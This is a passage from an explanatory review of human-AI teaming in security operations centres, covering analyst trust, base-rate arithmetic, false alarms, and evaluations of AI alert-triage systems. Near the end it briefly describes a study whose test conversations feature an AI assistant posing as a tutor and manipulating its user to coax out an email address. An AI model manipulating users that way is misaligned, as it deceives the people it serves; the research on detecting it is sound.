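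With feedback, participants' trust matched the detector's reliability more closely in both their ratings and their behaviour. The description increased only their reported trust. This is a reason to doubt that a label such as "95% accurate" would by itself lead analysts to check the right amount.

Feedback could also help explain why false "not malicious" verdicts are harder to catch at work. Analysts usually get feedback on an agent's false alarms but seldom on its misses, so months of experience could make them sceptical of its alarms while teaching them almost nothing about its misses. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and the Microsoft trial was too short to do so.

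The timing of the errors people notice may also matter. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had participants work through a sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI triage tool that was sometimes misleading. Some participants had a run of good recommendations early on and moved towards accepting the tool's advice almost automatically. They decided faster, disagreed less often and described their later decisions as "obvious". Participants who noticed early mistakes became sceptical, and they kept checking and overruling the tool even after its advice became correct.

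If this is right, a SOC's first week with an agent could affect how analysts use it long afterward. An agent that happens to do well at first would be especially dangerous, because nobody would be checking its work when it began to fail. After a bad start, analysts would keep repeating work that the agent had done properly.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper's methods section gives no sample size, and some participants were not professional analysts. Malamas and Koutras also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how some people could have met early errors and others early successes. Perhaps everyone saw the same mistakes and only some noticed them. In that case, the sceptics may have been more careful from the start, and the early errors would not have caused their scepticism.

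### Confident wording

Studies more consistently find that people follow advice more readily when it sounds certain. Malamas and Koutras observed that participants accepted assertive recommendations more often than hedged ones, and sometimes mentioned the tool's tone when explaining their decisions. Even participants who had been sceptical did so.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found something similar with language models. None of their 58 participants was a professional analyst. Thirty-four judged phishing emails with help from Llama 2, and 24 looked for intrusions in network records with help from GPT-4. Both models are now old. In the phishing task, a definite statement such as "this is a phishing email" raised the odds that a person would follow the model almost fivefold.

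Tariq and colleagues counted three phishing cases and five intrusion cases in which people gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. The numbers are small, but people had few chances to be misled. The model was wrong in only about six of the 48 intrusion sessions, so people may have followed it in most of those six. That would be a much higher rate than in the Microsoft trial, which is plausible for people who had never done the task and had little basis for disagreeing.

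Overall, people more often made the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer although the model had given them the right one. This happened in eight phishing cases and six intrusion cases, and cautious wording sometimes seemed to be the reason. Making an agent hedge everything would therefore cause errors too. The wording would help only if its confidence matched how likely the agent was to be right, but in the Microsoft trial the explanations for the planted misses were as fluent as the genuine ones.

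People don't always defer to AI in security work, though. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 master's students each read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The researchers varied only whether they attributed the final recommendation to a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students tended to disagree with the recommendation when they thought it came from AI.

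These students read whole reports and weighed a recommendation, with no queue to get through. An analyst with hundreds of alerts left has a strong reason to accept a "harmless" verdict, whatever they think of AI, because accepting it closes the alert.

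## How do false alarms and rare attacks affect analysts?

Analysts have long queues of harmless alerts mainly because attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how accurate a detector must be for most of its alarms to be real.

Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users that logs a million records a day. There are two attacks a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. If ten records count as one event, the detector judges 100,000 events a day, of which two are attacks. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

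P(attack, given an alarm) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the base rate (2 in 100,000), D is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, and F is the share of harmless events that do. The table shows the formula's result for several values of F.

| Harmless events that set off an alarm | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real, if the detector catches every attack | Alarms that are real, if it catches 70% |
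|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

If only two of 100,000 events are attacks, a detector that correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless events still produces about 50 false alarms for every real one. Catching more attacks barely helps because there are only two, so the detector has to get better at ignoring the other 99,998 events. People tend to overlook how rare attacks are when they hear that a test is "99% accurate", a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

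Axelsson acknowledged choosing these numbers by judgement. The conclusion doesn't depend much on them, as long as attacks are a tiny share of what the detector examines. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching increase in attacks.

When attacks are this rare, the absence of an alarm also looks more reassuring than it is. A vendor could truthfully claim that 99.9% of the alerts its agent closes are harmless even if the agent missed every attack.

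### Many false positives are correct detections

Axelsson's calculation treats every alarm without an attack as the detector's mistake, but analysts use the term "false positive" more loosely. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs. Fourteen of those surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false, but added, "but we still have to look at them."

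The interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from what one of them called benign triggers. These resemble Microsoft's "benign true positives", where the rule works but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may flag hundreds of a company's computers for running an outdated version of Java that an old application needs. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the detectors work.

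The distinction is useful, but "most" reflects analysts' impressions, not a count of alerts. Five of the seven SOCs were in Britain, and most were in the security industry. Survey respondents also gave very different figures for their own queues. One found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another considered 50 in every 200 legitimate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the question using measurements from a working SOC and puts attack attempts in a separate category.

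Benign triggers need a different remedy from false alarms. A more accurate detector would still find the old copies of Java, because they exist. Knowledge of the organisation helps. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before finding out that the customer had just bought it. One analyst had learned to check customers' working hours after a silence on a Friday turned out to be a normal day off. An AI triage system without this information would make the same mistakes, as the university SOC's Companion did with Cloudflare Tunnel.

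Some alarms fall between the two categories. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. "Drop table" is also the command for deleting a table of data. The rule matched the words it was written to detect, but it is hard to call that a correct detection.

A SOC can remove some of this noise before it reaches any AI. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined SOC rules for detecting intrusions in network traffic. Rules caused much more work if they did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, or if they repeated the same alert without a limit. Rules that matched a general characteristic of malicious behaviour also added work. People write such rules to catch more variants of an attack, so narrower versions could miss some. But one SOC that applied the study's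 design principles reduced its workload and maintained its coverage.

Analysts also add to the false alarms. Interviewees at companies that monitor other organisations' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts raised doubtful alarms with customers because they were afraid of looking incompetent or incurring fines. This gives customers more alarms to dismiss.

Dismissing alarms can have serious consequences. In 2013, a new detector at the US retailer Target spotted the malware attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm, which is plausible, but one case isn't enough to establish that earlier false alarms were the cause.

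### More false alarms, similar judgement

Axelsson expected that operators would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, so Axelsson based the prediction on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships.

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later tested the effect on 52 volunteers from a US university's computing mailing lists, security office and security courses. They analysed the results of 51. Each person judged 50 impossible-travel alarms, like the Madrid and São Paulo one, and chose whether to escalate them. For one group, 25 of the alarms were false. For the other, 43 were false and only seven were real. (Their "false-alarm rates" of 50% and 86% are shares of alarms, whereas Axelsson's rates are shares of harmless events.)

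*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) modelled its alarms on real ones from the university. In one true alarm, an account signed in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, through ordinary internet providers in both cities. In one false alarm, the user's computer was in London while their phone appeared to be in Miami, because a phone abroad may connect through its home network. Participants had a written playbook with typical travel times and advice on such cases. They had no time limit, no feedback during the main task, and no information about how reliable the alarms were.

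| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, median | 80% | 33% |
| Recall, median | 83% | 86% |
| Recall, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Alarms judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |

Axelsson's arithmetic explains most of the fall in precision. Someone with the first group's median scores would escalate about 21 of the 25 real alarms and five of the 25 false ones, or one false alarm in five. With the same accuracy on the second group's alarms, that person would escalate about six real alarms and nine false ones, for a precision of about 40%. The second group's actual median was 33% and its mean was 42%. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. The extra false alarms therefore led to more wasted investigations without making people noticeably worse at judging each alarm.

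The second group took 40% longer. Layman and Roden suggest that people put more effort into checking an unreliable system, or that they saw too few real alarms to learn to recognise them quickly. A simpler possibility is that false alarms take longer to judge. If a real alarm took about 8 seconds to recognise and a false one about 24 seconds to rule out, the different mix of alarms would account for the whole gap. Layman and Roden did not compare the times for real and false alarms, but in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts working without the agent spent longer on harmless emails than on malicious ones.

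They also found no significant difference in recall, which is reassuring but far from conclusive. With only seven real alarms, a single miss lowered a person's recall by 14 points. The medians were almost the same, but the mean was nine points lower in the group with more false alarms. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the effect of more false alarms on mean recall could plausibly be anything from a 3-point improvement to a 21-point fall. A fall close to 21 points would matter a great deal to a SOC.

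### When attacks become rare

Other experiments have found that people do miss more attacks when attacks are less common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants do simulated clerical work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so the same percentage-point drop in the attack rate reduced accuracy more when attacks were already rare.

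Each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks among 300 emails, compared with 60 in the 20% group. The task also resembles an office worker's job more than an analyst's, since participants had ordinary email work to do. But the effect does not seem specific to email. Sawyer (2015), in a doctoral dissertation, also found that people made simulated driving and battlefield decisions more accurately when targets were more frequent.

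Time pressure may be part of the reason. In *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), 24 people watched a scrolling display of network addresses for 40 minutes and pressed a key when an address and its port number matched an earlier entry. When the display updated every 7.5 seconds, participants caught 89% of the matches whether these appeared in 5% or 20% of updates. When it updated twice as fast, they caught 77% if matches appeared in 20% of updates and 56% if they appeared in 5%. Each condition had only six people, and the difference in the effect of rarity between the two speeds narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all conditions, detection fell from about 80% in the first half-hour to 69% in the last ten minutes.

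When attacks are rare, people can also fail to learn what one looks like. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012) gave 38 people ten rounds of training, each with 25 network events. One group saw three threats per round, and the other saw 13. An event was a threat if it came from a user outside the company and had an alert attached, but participants had to discover this rule themselves. After each round, they learned how many threats they had caught or missed, but not which ones.

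Both groups then took the same test, in which eight of 25 events were threats. People who had trained with many threats caught 81% of them, and people who had trained with few caught 37%. Their explanations suggest this was because the first group often used the alerts, which were part of the true rule, while the second relied more on whether the word "malicious" appeared, an unreliable sign.

The second group seems to have learned the wrong signs of a threat. Expecting few attacks can't easily explain this result, because the group's detection rate fell from 47% to 37% even though threats were much more common in the test than in its training. The payments also gave participants little reason to look for better signs. They gained a cent for each correct answer and lost a cent for each wrong one, so someone who called everything harmless in the low-threat training would have earned 19 of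 a possible 25 cents per round.

These experiments are less contradictory than they first appear.

| Experiment | How common attacks were | Attacks caught | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layman and Roden | 50% or 14% | 83% or 86% (medians) | Written guidance, no time limit |
| Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, slow display | 20% or 5% | 89% or 89% | Known target, 7.5 seconds per update |
| Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, fast display | 20% or 5% | 77% or 56% | Known target, 3.75 seconds per update |
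| Dutt and colleagues | 52% or 12% in training, 32% in the test | 81% or 37% | Unknown rule, new event every 4 seconds |
| Sawyer and Hancock | 20%, 5% or 1% | Significantly fewer at 1% | Attacks mixed with clerical work |

Layman and Roden's participants had a playbook, so they did not need many examples to learn the signs of an attack. They had unlimited time, and even in the condition where attacks were rarer, one alarm in seven was real. Layman and Roden suggest that recall may suffer only when real alarms are very rare, as in Sawyer and Hancock's 1% condition. Their own study also had few real alarms, which may have hidden a modest fall in recall. No experiment varied rarity, time and guidance together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

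Better feedback might partly prevent the learning problem. *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions* (Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues, 2020) studied pairs of people who played an attacker and a defender for 100 rounds. The defender saw alerts that were right 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and found out after each round whether there had been an attack. The defender lost 15 points for a missed attack and 5 for an unnecessary defence.

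Defenders learned to use the alerts quite sensibly. In data from an earlier experiment with 100 pairs, they defended about as often with 50%-accurate alerts, which are no better than a coin toss, as with no alerts. With 90%-accurate alerts, they tended to defend when warned. With 10%-accurate alerts, they tended to do the opposite of what the alert indicated, which is right, because a 10%-accurate alert is as informative as a 90%-accurate one. Aggarwal and colleagues found similar responses in 68 new pairs. Analysts seldom get the feedback on missed attacks that these defenders had.

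### What AI filtering does to the queue

An AI triage system makes attacks more common among the alerts it escalates and rarer among the ones it closes. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 1% of them malicious, and its system escalates 95% of the malicious alerts and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Alerts | Attacks among them | How common attacks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
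| Escalated to analysts | 590 | 95 | About 1 in 6 (16%) |
| Closed by the system | 9,410 | 5 | About 1 in 1,900 |

Filtering makes the analysts' main task easier. At five minutes per alert, they can clear the escalated queue in about 49 hours and reach an attack about every half hour. About 84% of these alerts are false alarms, close to the 86% in Layman and Roden's harder condition, where the typical participant still caught most of the attacks. Without the filter, analysts would face the 1% attack rate at which Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst.

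Analysts probably find it much harder to spot attacks among alerts that an AI has closed, because so few of those alerts are attacks. This is inferred from experiments on rarity, none of which tested people on AI-closed alerts. Attacks are about 19 times rarer among these alerts than in Sawyer and Hancock's 1% condition. Nobody knows whether accuracy follows the same downward trend at such low rates, and an analyst who reviews a small batch without time pressure might remain careful.

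By the signal-detection formula given earlier, a careful reviewer should demand 19 times as much evidence to flag a closed alert as to flag an unfiltered one, so some additional misses would be rational. Sawyer and Hancock treat the prevalence effect as a loss beyond what the low number of attacks would justify.

Axelsson's argument also applies to the human reviewer. Suppose someone reads all 9,410 closed alerts, catches four of the five attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts. They would raise about 470 false alarms, and less than 1% of their flags would be real attacks, so colleagues who received the flags would have good reason to tire of them. Even if the reviewer caught all five attacks, at five minutes per alert the work would take about 157 hours per attack found.

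The reviewer may also have learned from the wrong examples. An analyst who works mainly on the escalated queue sees plenty of attacks, which should help, as frequent threats helped Dutt and colleagues' participants. But the system recognised all of those attacks, and the five it missed in the closed pile may look quite different. If the reviewer can see the "harmless" verdict, it may also mislead them, as it did in the phishing trial, where the planted miss was one of only 20 cleared emails.

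Sawyer and Hancock call the general problem a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. In the example, raising the system's recall to 99% would leave one attack among 9,406 closed alerts. That is better for the organisation than five, but it gives reviewers less practice at finding the system's mistakes. If recall later fell to 80%, there would be 20 attacks among the closed alerts, and someone who read 200 of those alerts at random would still have about a 65% chance of seeing none of the attacks.

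## Do analysts and AI decide better together than apart?

Suppose analysts alone judge 70% of alerts correctly, an AI triage system alone judges 90% correctly, and analysts who see the system's verdicts judge 85% correctly. The combination is 15 percentage points more accurate than the analysts alone but 5 points less accurate than the system alone. Both comparisons are accurate, so a vendor could advertise the first while a sceptic cites the second.

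Comparing analysts who have the AI with analysts who don't shows whether the tool helps them, and comparing the analyst and AI together with the AI alone shows whether keeping a person in the decision helps. The strictest test compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. In the example, the AI does better alone than the analysts do, so the pair would have to beat the AI, and it doesn't. If the AI alone scored only 60% and the pair 65%, the pair would beat the AI but still do worse than the analysts alone.

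### Analysts with a tool and without one

Most evidence from security work concerns the first comparison. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 148 participants investigated two alerts, one about public access to a storage bucket in Amazon's cloud and the other about failed logins to Microsoft Entra, a sign-in service. Williams's *AI tools boost speed & accuracy for security analysts in SOCs* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned people to work by hand or with Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation tool.

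| | By hand | With Dropzone |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether the storage alert needed further action | 68% | 97% |
| Judged correctly whether the login alert needed further action | 63% | 85% |
| Fall in completeness from the first alert to the second | 29% | 16% |

People with the tool were also 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. Completeness is the share of seven expected steps that a participant clearly covered.

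Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project. The Alliance says its own analysts interpreted the data and Dropzone did not influence the findings. Random assignment also makes the result much more convincing than one from a customer survey.

But the experiment used only two alerts and didn't score the tool alone. If Dropzone was right about both, anyone who copied its answers would have scored 100%, and 15% of the assisted participants rejected or misread a correct answer about the login alert. In that case, analysts did better with the tool than without it, but worse than the tool would have done alone. The experiment also can't show what would have happened if the tool had been wrong. The Alliance attributes the fall in completeness to fatigue, but the alert also changed, and the second may have been harder to document.

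Microsoft's earlier trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, were similar. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Microsoft Security Copilot*, Edelman describes outside participants summarising incidents, analysing scripts, writing reports and following guided responses in a copy of Microsoft's security software built for the experiment. Both novices and professionals were faster and more accurate with the assistant.

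Microsoft has also looked for these gains in working SOCs. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adopting an AI assistant was associated with a 30.13% fall in the average time to resolve an incident. James Bono also ran the phishing trial. Tech Hero, an IT company that redistributes the paper, says the sample covered over 95,000 incidents in more than 150 organisations. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) found improvements in four more measures: alerts per incident, the chance that a team reopens an incident, the time to classify a data-loss alert, and the time to resolve conflicts between device policies.

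These numbers come from real work, but organisations chose whether to use the assistant. A company that buys one may also be hiring analysts or tidying its detection rules in the same months, and either could shorten investigations. Both papers warn that such unobserved differences prevent a causal conclusion. One Microsoft brochure nonetheless states, without this caveat, that Copilot reduces alerts per incident by 23%.

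Resolution time also measures speed rather than judgement, so a team could achieve an excellent average by closing every alert unread. The rate of reopened incidents is a better measure of quality, but a team reopens an incident only after somebody notices a mistake, so a missed attack that nobody discovers counts as a success.

### Software that copies analysts

Some SOCs already let software decide alone. Sophos, which monitors other organisations' systems, uses a program called AACT to close alerts before its analysts see them. AACT predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert, mainly from what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*).

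For the Madrid sign-in, AACT would calculate how often analysts had recently investigated alerts involving the same account or address, rather than look up the São Paulo address. It would do the same for impossible-travel alerts, both at this company and across all customers. A classifier combines these rates with a few other facts, such as how long ago this kind of alert last appeared, and returns a probability. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the system closes the alert. Otherwise, it sends the alert to an analyst with a score and the main reasons for it.

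Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. It wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation, which Turcotte and colleagues say is less than one a week per customer. In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert also set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly.

Sophos estimates AACT's misses by sending analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed, drawn from every category so that unusual kinds get checked too. This makes the result stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The sample also provides fresh training data, since Sophos excludes alerts AACT closed itself from training so that the system doesn't learn from its own decisions.

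However, analysts also judge the sample, so the 1.36% measures how often they disagree with the software. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are attacks, and analysts escalate 80 of the attacks and no harmless alerts. Their decisions become the official labels. The table shows how two systems score against those labels, one that copies the analysts exactly and one that also catches 15 of the 20 attacks they missed.

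| | Copies the analysts | Catches 15 more attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, according to the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Precision, according to the labels | 100% | 84% |
| True recall | 80% | 95% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |

The better system scores lower because its 15 extra catches are counted as false alarms. A system that repeated every mistake the analysts made would get the highest possible score. These labels can be used to test whether software would save analysts' time without changing their decisions, but not whether it would decide better than they do.

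Sophos customers often report mislabelled alerts, which staff then correct, but this only works for attacks that a customer notices. AACT missed two security events entirely, both because it had learned to repeat analysts' labelling mistakes. Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to labels on which several analysts agree. This would help with careless errors, but not with attacks that fool all the analysts.

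The evaluation of CORTEX, the multi-agent system described earlier, has the same difficulty. One agent decides which of seven standard investigations an alert needs, others gather the evidence for each, and another combines their findings into a verdict. Wei and colleagues scored CORTEX against verdicts from recorded SOC investigations. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Splitting the work brought the software closer to the recorded verdicts, but some of the remaining disagreements may be the analysts' mistakes.

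Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but don't report it separately. They also define the false-positive rate oddly, computing it on "non-actionable" verdicts that disagree with the record. Read literally, that definition would describe missed attacks.

### Testing AI on staged attacks

Researchers who stage an attack themselves know which events belong to it, so they don't have to depend on analysts' labels. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company and tested AI agents on 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack.

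The researchers built five common kinds of agent on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest made a few searches and answered. Another searched step by step, a third took a majority vote of three investigations, a fourth reviewed its own answers, and the fifth wrote and answered questions to check its work. The simplest did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

The agents' search logs help explain why. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. It treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it may have run the wrong search. Self-review made matters worse, with one agent correcting 16 wrong decisions but changing 79 right ones to wrong.

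Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A second looks for contradictions and gaps without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third makes the final decision and is instructed to require more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

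That is a large improvement with the same model, but the test was easier than it sounds. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have chosen that filter without knowing which alerts were attacks, but AIDA's score mostly measures how well it recognises one noisy stage of an attack, in which the intruder scans a website. It missed four of the five attack alerts from other stages. It did better on a second simulated company with more varied attacks, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts.

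Simple rules can outperform more elaborate systems. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model on 1.59 million grouped alerts from the same family of simulations. When only a quarter of the queue could be reviewed, the model's choices included 6.0% of the attack groups. Ranking the groups by number of alerts captured 42.4%, and picking at random would have captured about 25%. The model was given only the name of each alert and rough counts, so this result is about triage without context. Agents that can search the logs have much more information.

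Even when they can run searches, current models leave gaps in longer investigations. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models 370 cases based on reported intrusions by advanced attackers. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that could be found in the logs, but the records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. An analyst who checks such a report by following its citations would therefore miss many of the attack actions the model had evidence for, as well as all those it failed to find.

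### When a pair beats both of its members

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, MIT Sloan reports, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, which is the strictest comparison. Pairs tended to do well when people were better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. In an example from Clark (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, AI alone was 73% accurate at spotting fake reviews, and giving people the final say lowered accuracy.

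Pairs in the meta-analysis often did poorly at making decisions and showed more promise at creating content, according to MIT Sloan's press release. In security work, triage is a decision, while writing incident summaries is content creation. In a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents that Banstola and colleagues describe, summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Having analysts and the model write them together could save effort and make the summaries more readable.

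Some arithmetic shows why pairs so often disappoint. Assume that the pair is right when both members are right and wrong when both are wrong. Then:

pair's accuracy = A + cU − wV

Suppose only the analyst is right in a share U of cases, and only the AI is right in a share V. The pair correctly sides with the analyst in a fraction c of the first group and mistakenly does so in a fraction w of the second. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone only if cU is larger than wV, meaning that siding with the analyst corrects more errors than it introduces.

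If U is zero, the person has nothing to add. If c and w are equal, the person can't tell good AI answers from bad ones, and the pair's accuracy always falls between the person's and the AI's. The pair can beat both only if the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases and someone or something can tell which of them is right.

Tsegai and colleagues' five simple agents made different mistakes, but that alone isn't enough to make their combined decisions better. The best agent caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts, while the five together caught 199. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by any agent would catch all 199, but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts. To get the extra catches without the extra false alarms, it would need to know which agent was right about each alert.

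*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of more than 420 people recruited online with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered general knowledge, long texts, reasoning and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases.

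These figures imply that only the model was right in about 28% of cases, roughly three times the share in which only the person was right. To improve on the model, people would have to overrule it at more than three times the rate when only they were right as when only the model was right. Someone who overruled it in 60% of the first kind of case and 20% of the second would seem to have good judgement, but the pair would still do slightly worse than the model alone.

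Xu and colleagues first had software choose between the model's answer and the people's by comparing their confidence. A perfect choice each time would have scored about 78%. The software scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone, and the experiment was far too small to detect such a difference reliably. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If the same were true in triage, a SOC that reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would miss many of the worst mistakes.

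They then took 122 questions on which the model had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Nearly all the reliable gain came on questions the model had answered correctly. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

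The suggestions did less harm than the 61% implies. People saw two suggestions, and 22% of those who adopted one on these questions were right, presumably because the model's second choice was sometimes correct. Without help, people got only 19% of the same questions right, so the suggestions mostly replaced wrong answers with other wrong answers. The bigger problem is that people accepted bad suggestions nearly as readily as good ones, which made them a poor safeguard when the model was wrong.

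These participants were not experts, and their low scores leave little room for the pair to do well. Professional analysts would presumably be right more often when an agent is wrong, especially about their own organisation. The university analysts who knew why Cloudflare Tunnel was harmless also knew that the Companion didn't have this information, which is close to ideal for a pair. But this knowledge helped them dismiss false alarms, and analysts have no similar clue when an agent misses an attack and confidently labels it "harmless".

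In one set of conversations from the deception questions, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to manipulate its user. People were better at noticing attempts to coax out an email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links. A SOC might use this kind of difference, instead of confidence scores, to decide who should judge which kind of alert. The pattern needs a new test, though, because Xu and colleagues noticed it afterwards and the set included only 60 conversations.

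### A small success on security tasks

One security experiment found that people and language models did better together than either did alone. Tariq and colleagues, whose findings on confident wording appeared earlier, compared their 58 non-experts with the language models and with the two together.

| | Model alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
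| Phishing, recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing, F1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Intrusions, precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusions, recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusions, F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

People and the model complemented each other in detecting intrusions. The model missed half of the intrusions but raised no false alarms, while people made both kinds of mistake. Together they caught more intrusions than either did alone. In each task, people corrected a wrong answer 14 times after the model gave the right one, which was more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

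However, the scores for the model alone are based on only six emails and four network records. They are consistent with the model catching all three phishing emails, with two false alarms, and one of the two intrusions. If it had caught the other intrusion, it would have scored 100% on that task and easily beaten the pair. Practice may also account for some of the improvement in the intrusion task, because everyone worked alone first and with the model second. The gain was smaller in the phishing task, where the researchers varied the order.

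Accuracy and F1 also don't account for how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. An analyst who reopens 20 harmless alerts and finds one attack has lowered the team's accuracy but may have prevented a breach. Vaccaro and colleagues' average is therefore a good reason to doubt that adding an analyst improves overall accuracy, but a weaker reason to stop analysts from looking for missed attacks.

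### Is the evidence good enough for AI to work alone?

In a May 2026 survey of 119 publications on alert screening, Ndichu and colleagues found many sophisticated systems but comparatively little evidence that they stay effective in real SOCs, where the data, the organisation and the attacks keep changing. They graded the 87 most relevant publications by where the evidence came from. Studies in working SOCs got the top grade, public benchmarks and realistic simulations the next, and small or synthetic tests the lowest. Only a small subset earned the top grade. On that evidence, full autonomy would be hard to justify.

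The results from autumn 2026 weaken one argument for caution, that language models can't triage safely. A SOC manager might have concluded this from the five simple agents alone. AIDA had over 90% fewer misses than those agents without using a better model, and Tsegai and colleagues got almost the same score with a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5 9B. Newer models would probably improve the simple agents too.

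But by the survey's grading, AIDA has second-grade evidence, as do the other new benchmarks. They show that AI can do more than it could a year ago, but not how often it misses attacks in a particular company's queue. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts rather than a replacement, but have not tested how analysts would use it.

Unlike AIDA, AACT has field evidence, but for a narrower job. It closes alerts that resemble ones analysts have repeatedly closed, and Sophos keeps checking a sample. This evidence reasonably supports letting software handle familiar alerts alone, provided the sampling continues. It offers little support for an agent that investigates an unfamiliar alert and reaches its own conclusion.

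The evidence for letting AI act alone is weak, but that does not support the usual alternative, in which an analyst approves each verdict. The security experiments that support this arrangement mostly compare assisted analysts with unassisted ones, and the only one that also tested the AI alone used non-experts and ten examples. A convincing trial would give the same few hundred alerts to professional analysts, an AI system, and the two together. The alerts would come from staged attacks and ordinary work, and would include some that the AI gets wrong without any tampering. The trial would count missed attacks and false alarms separately, so that each SOC could weigh them by how much each matters to it.

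## Does the evidence support a fixed split of decisions?

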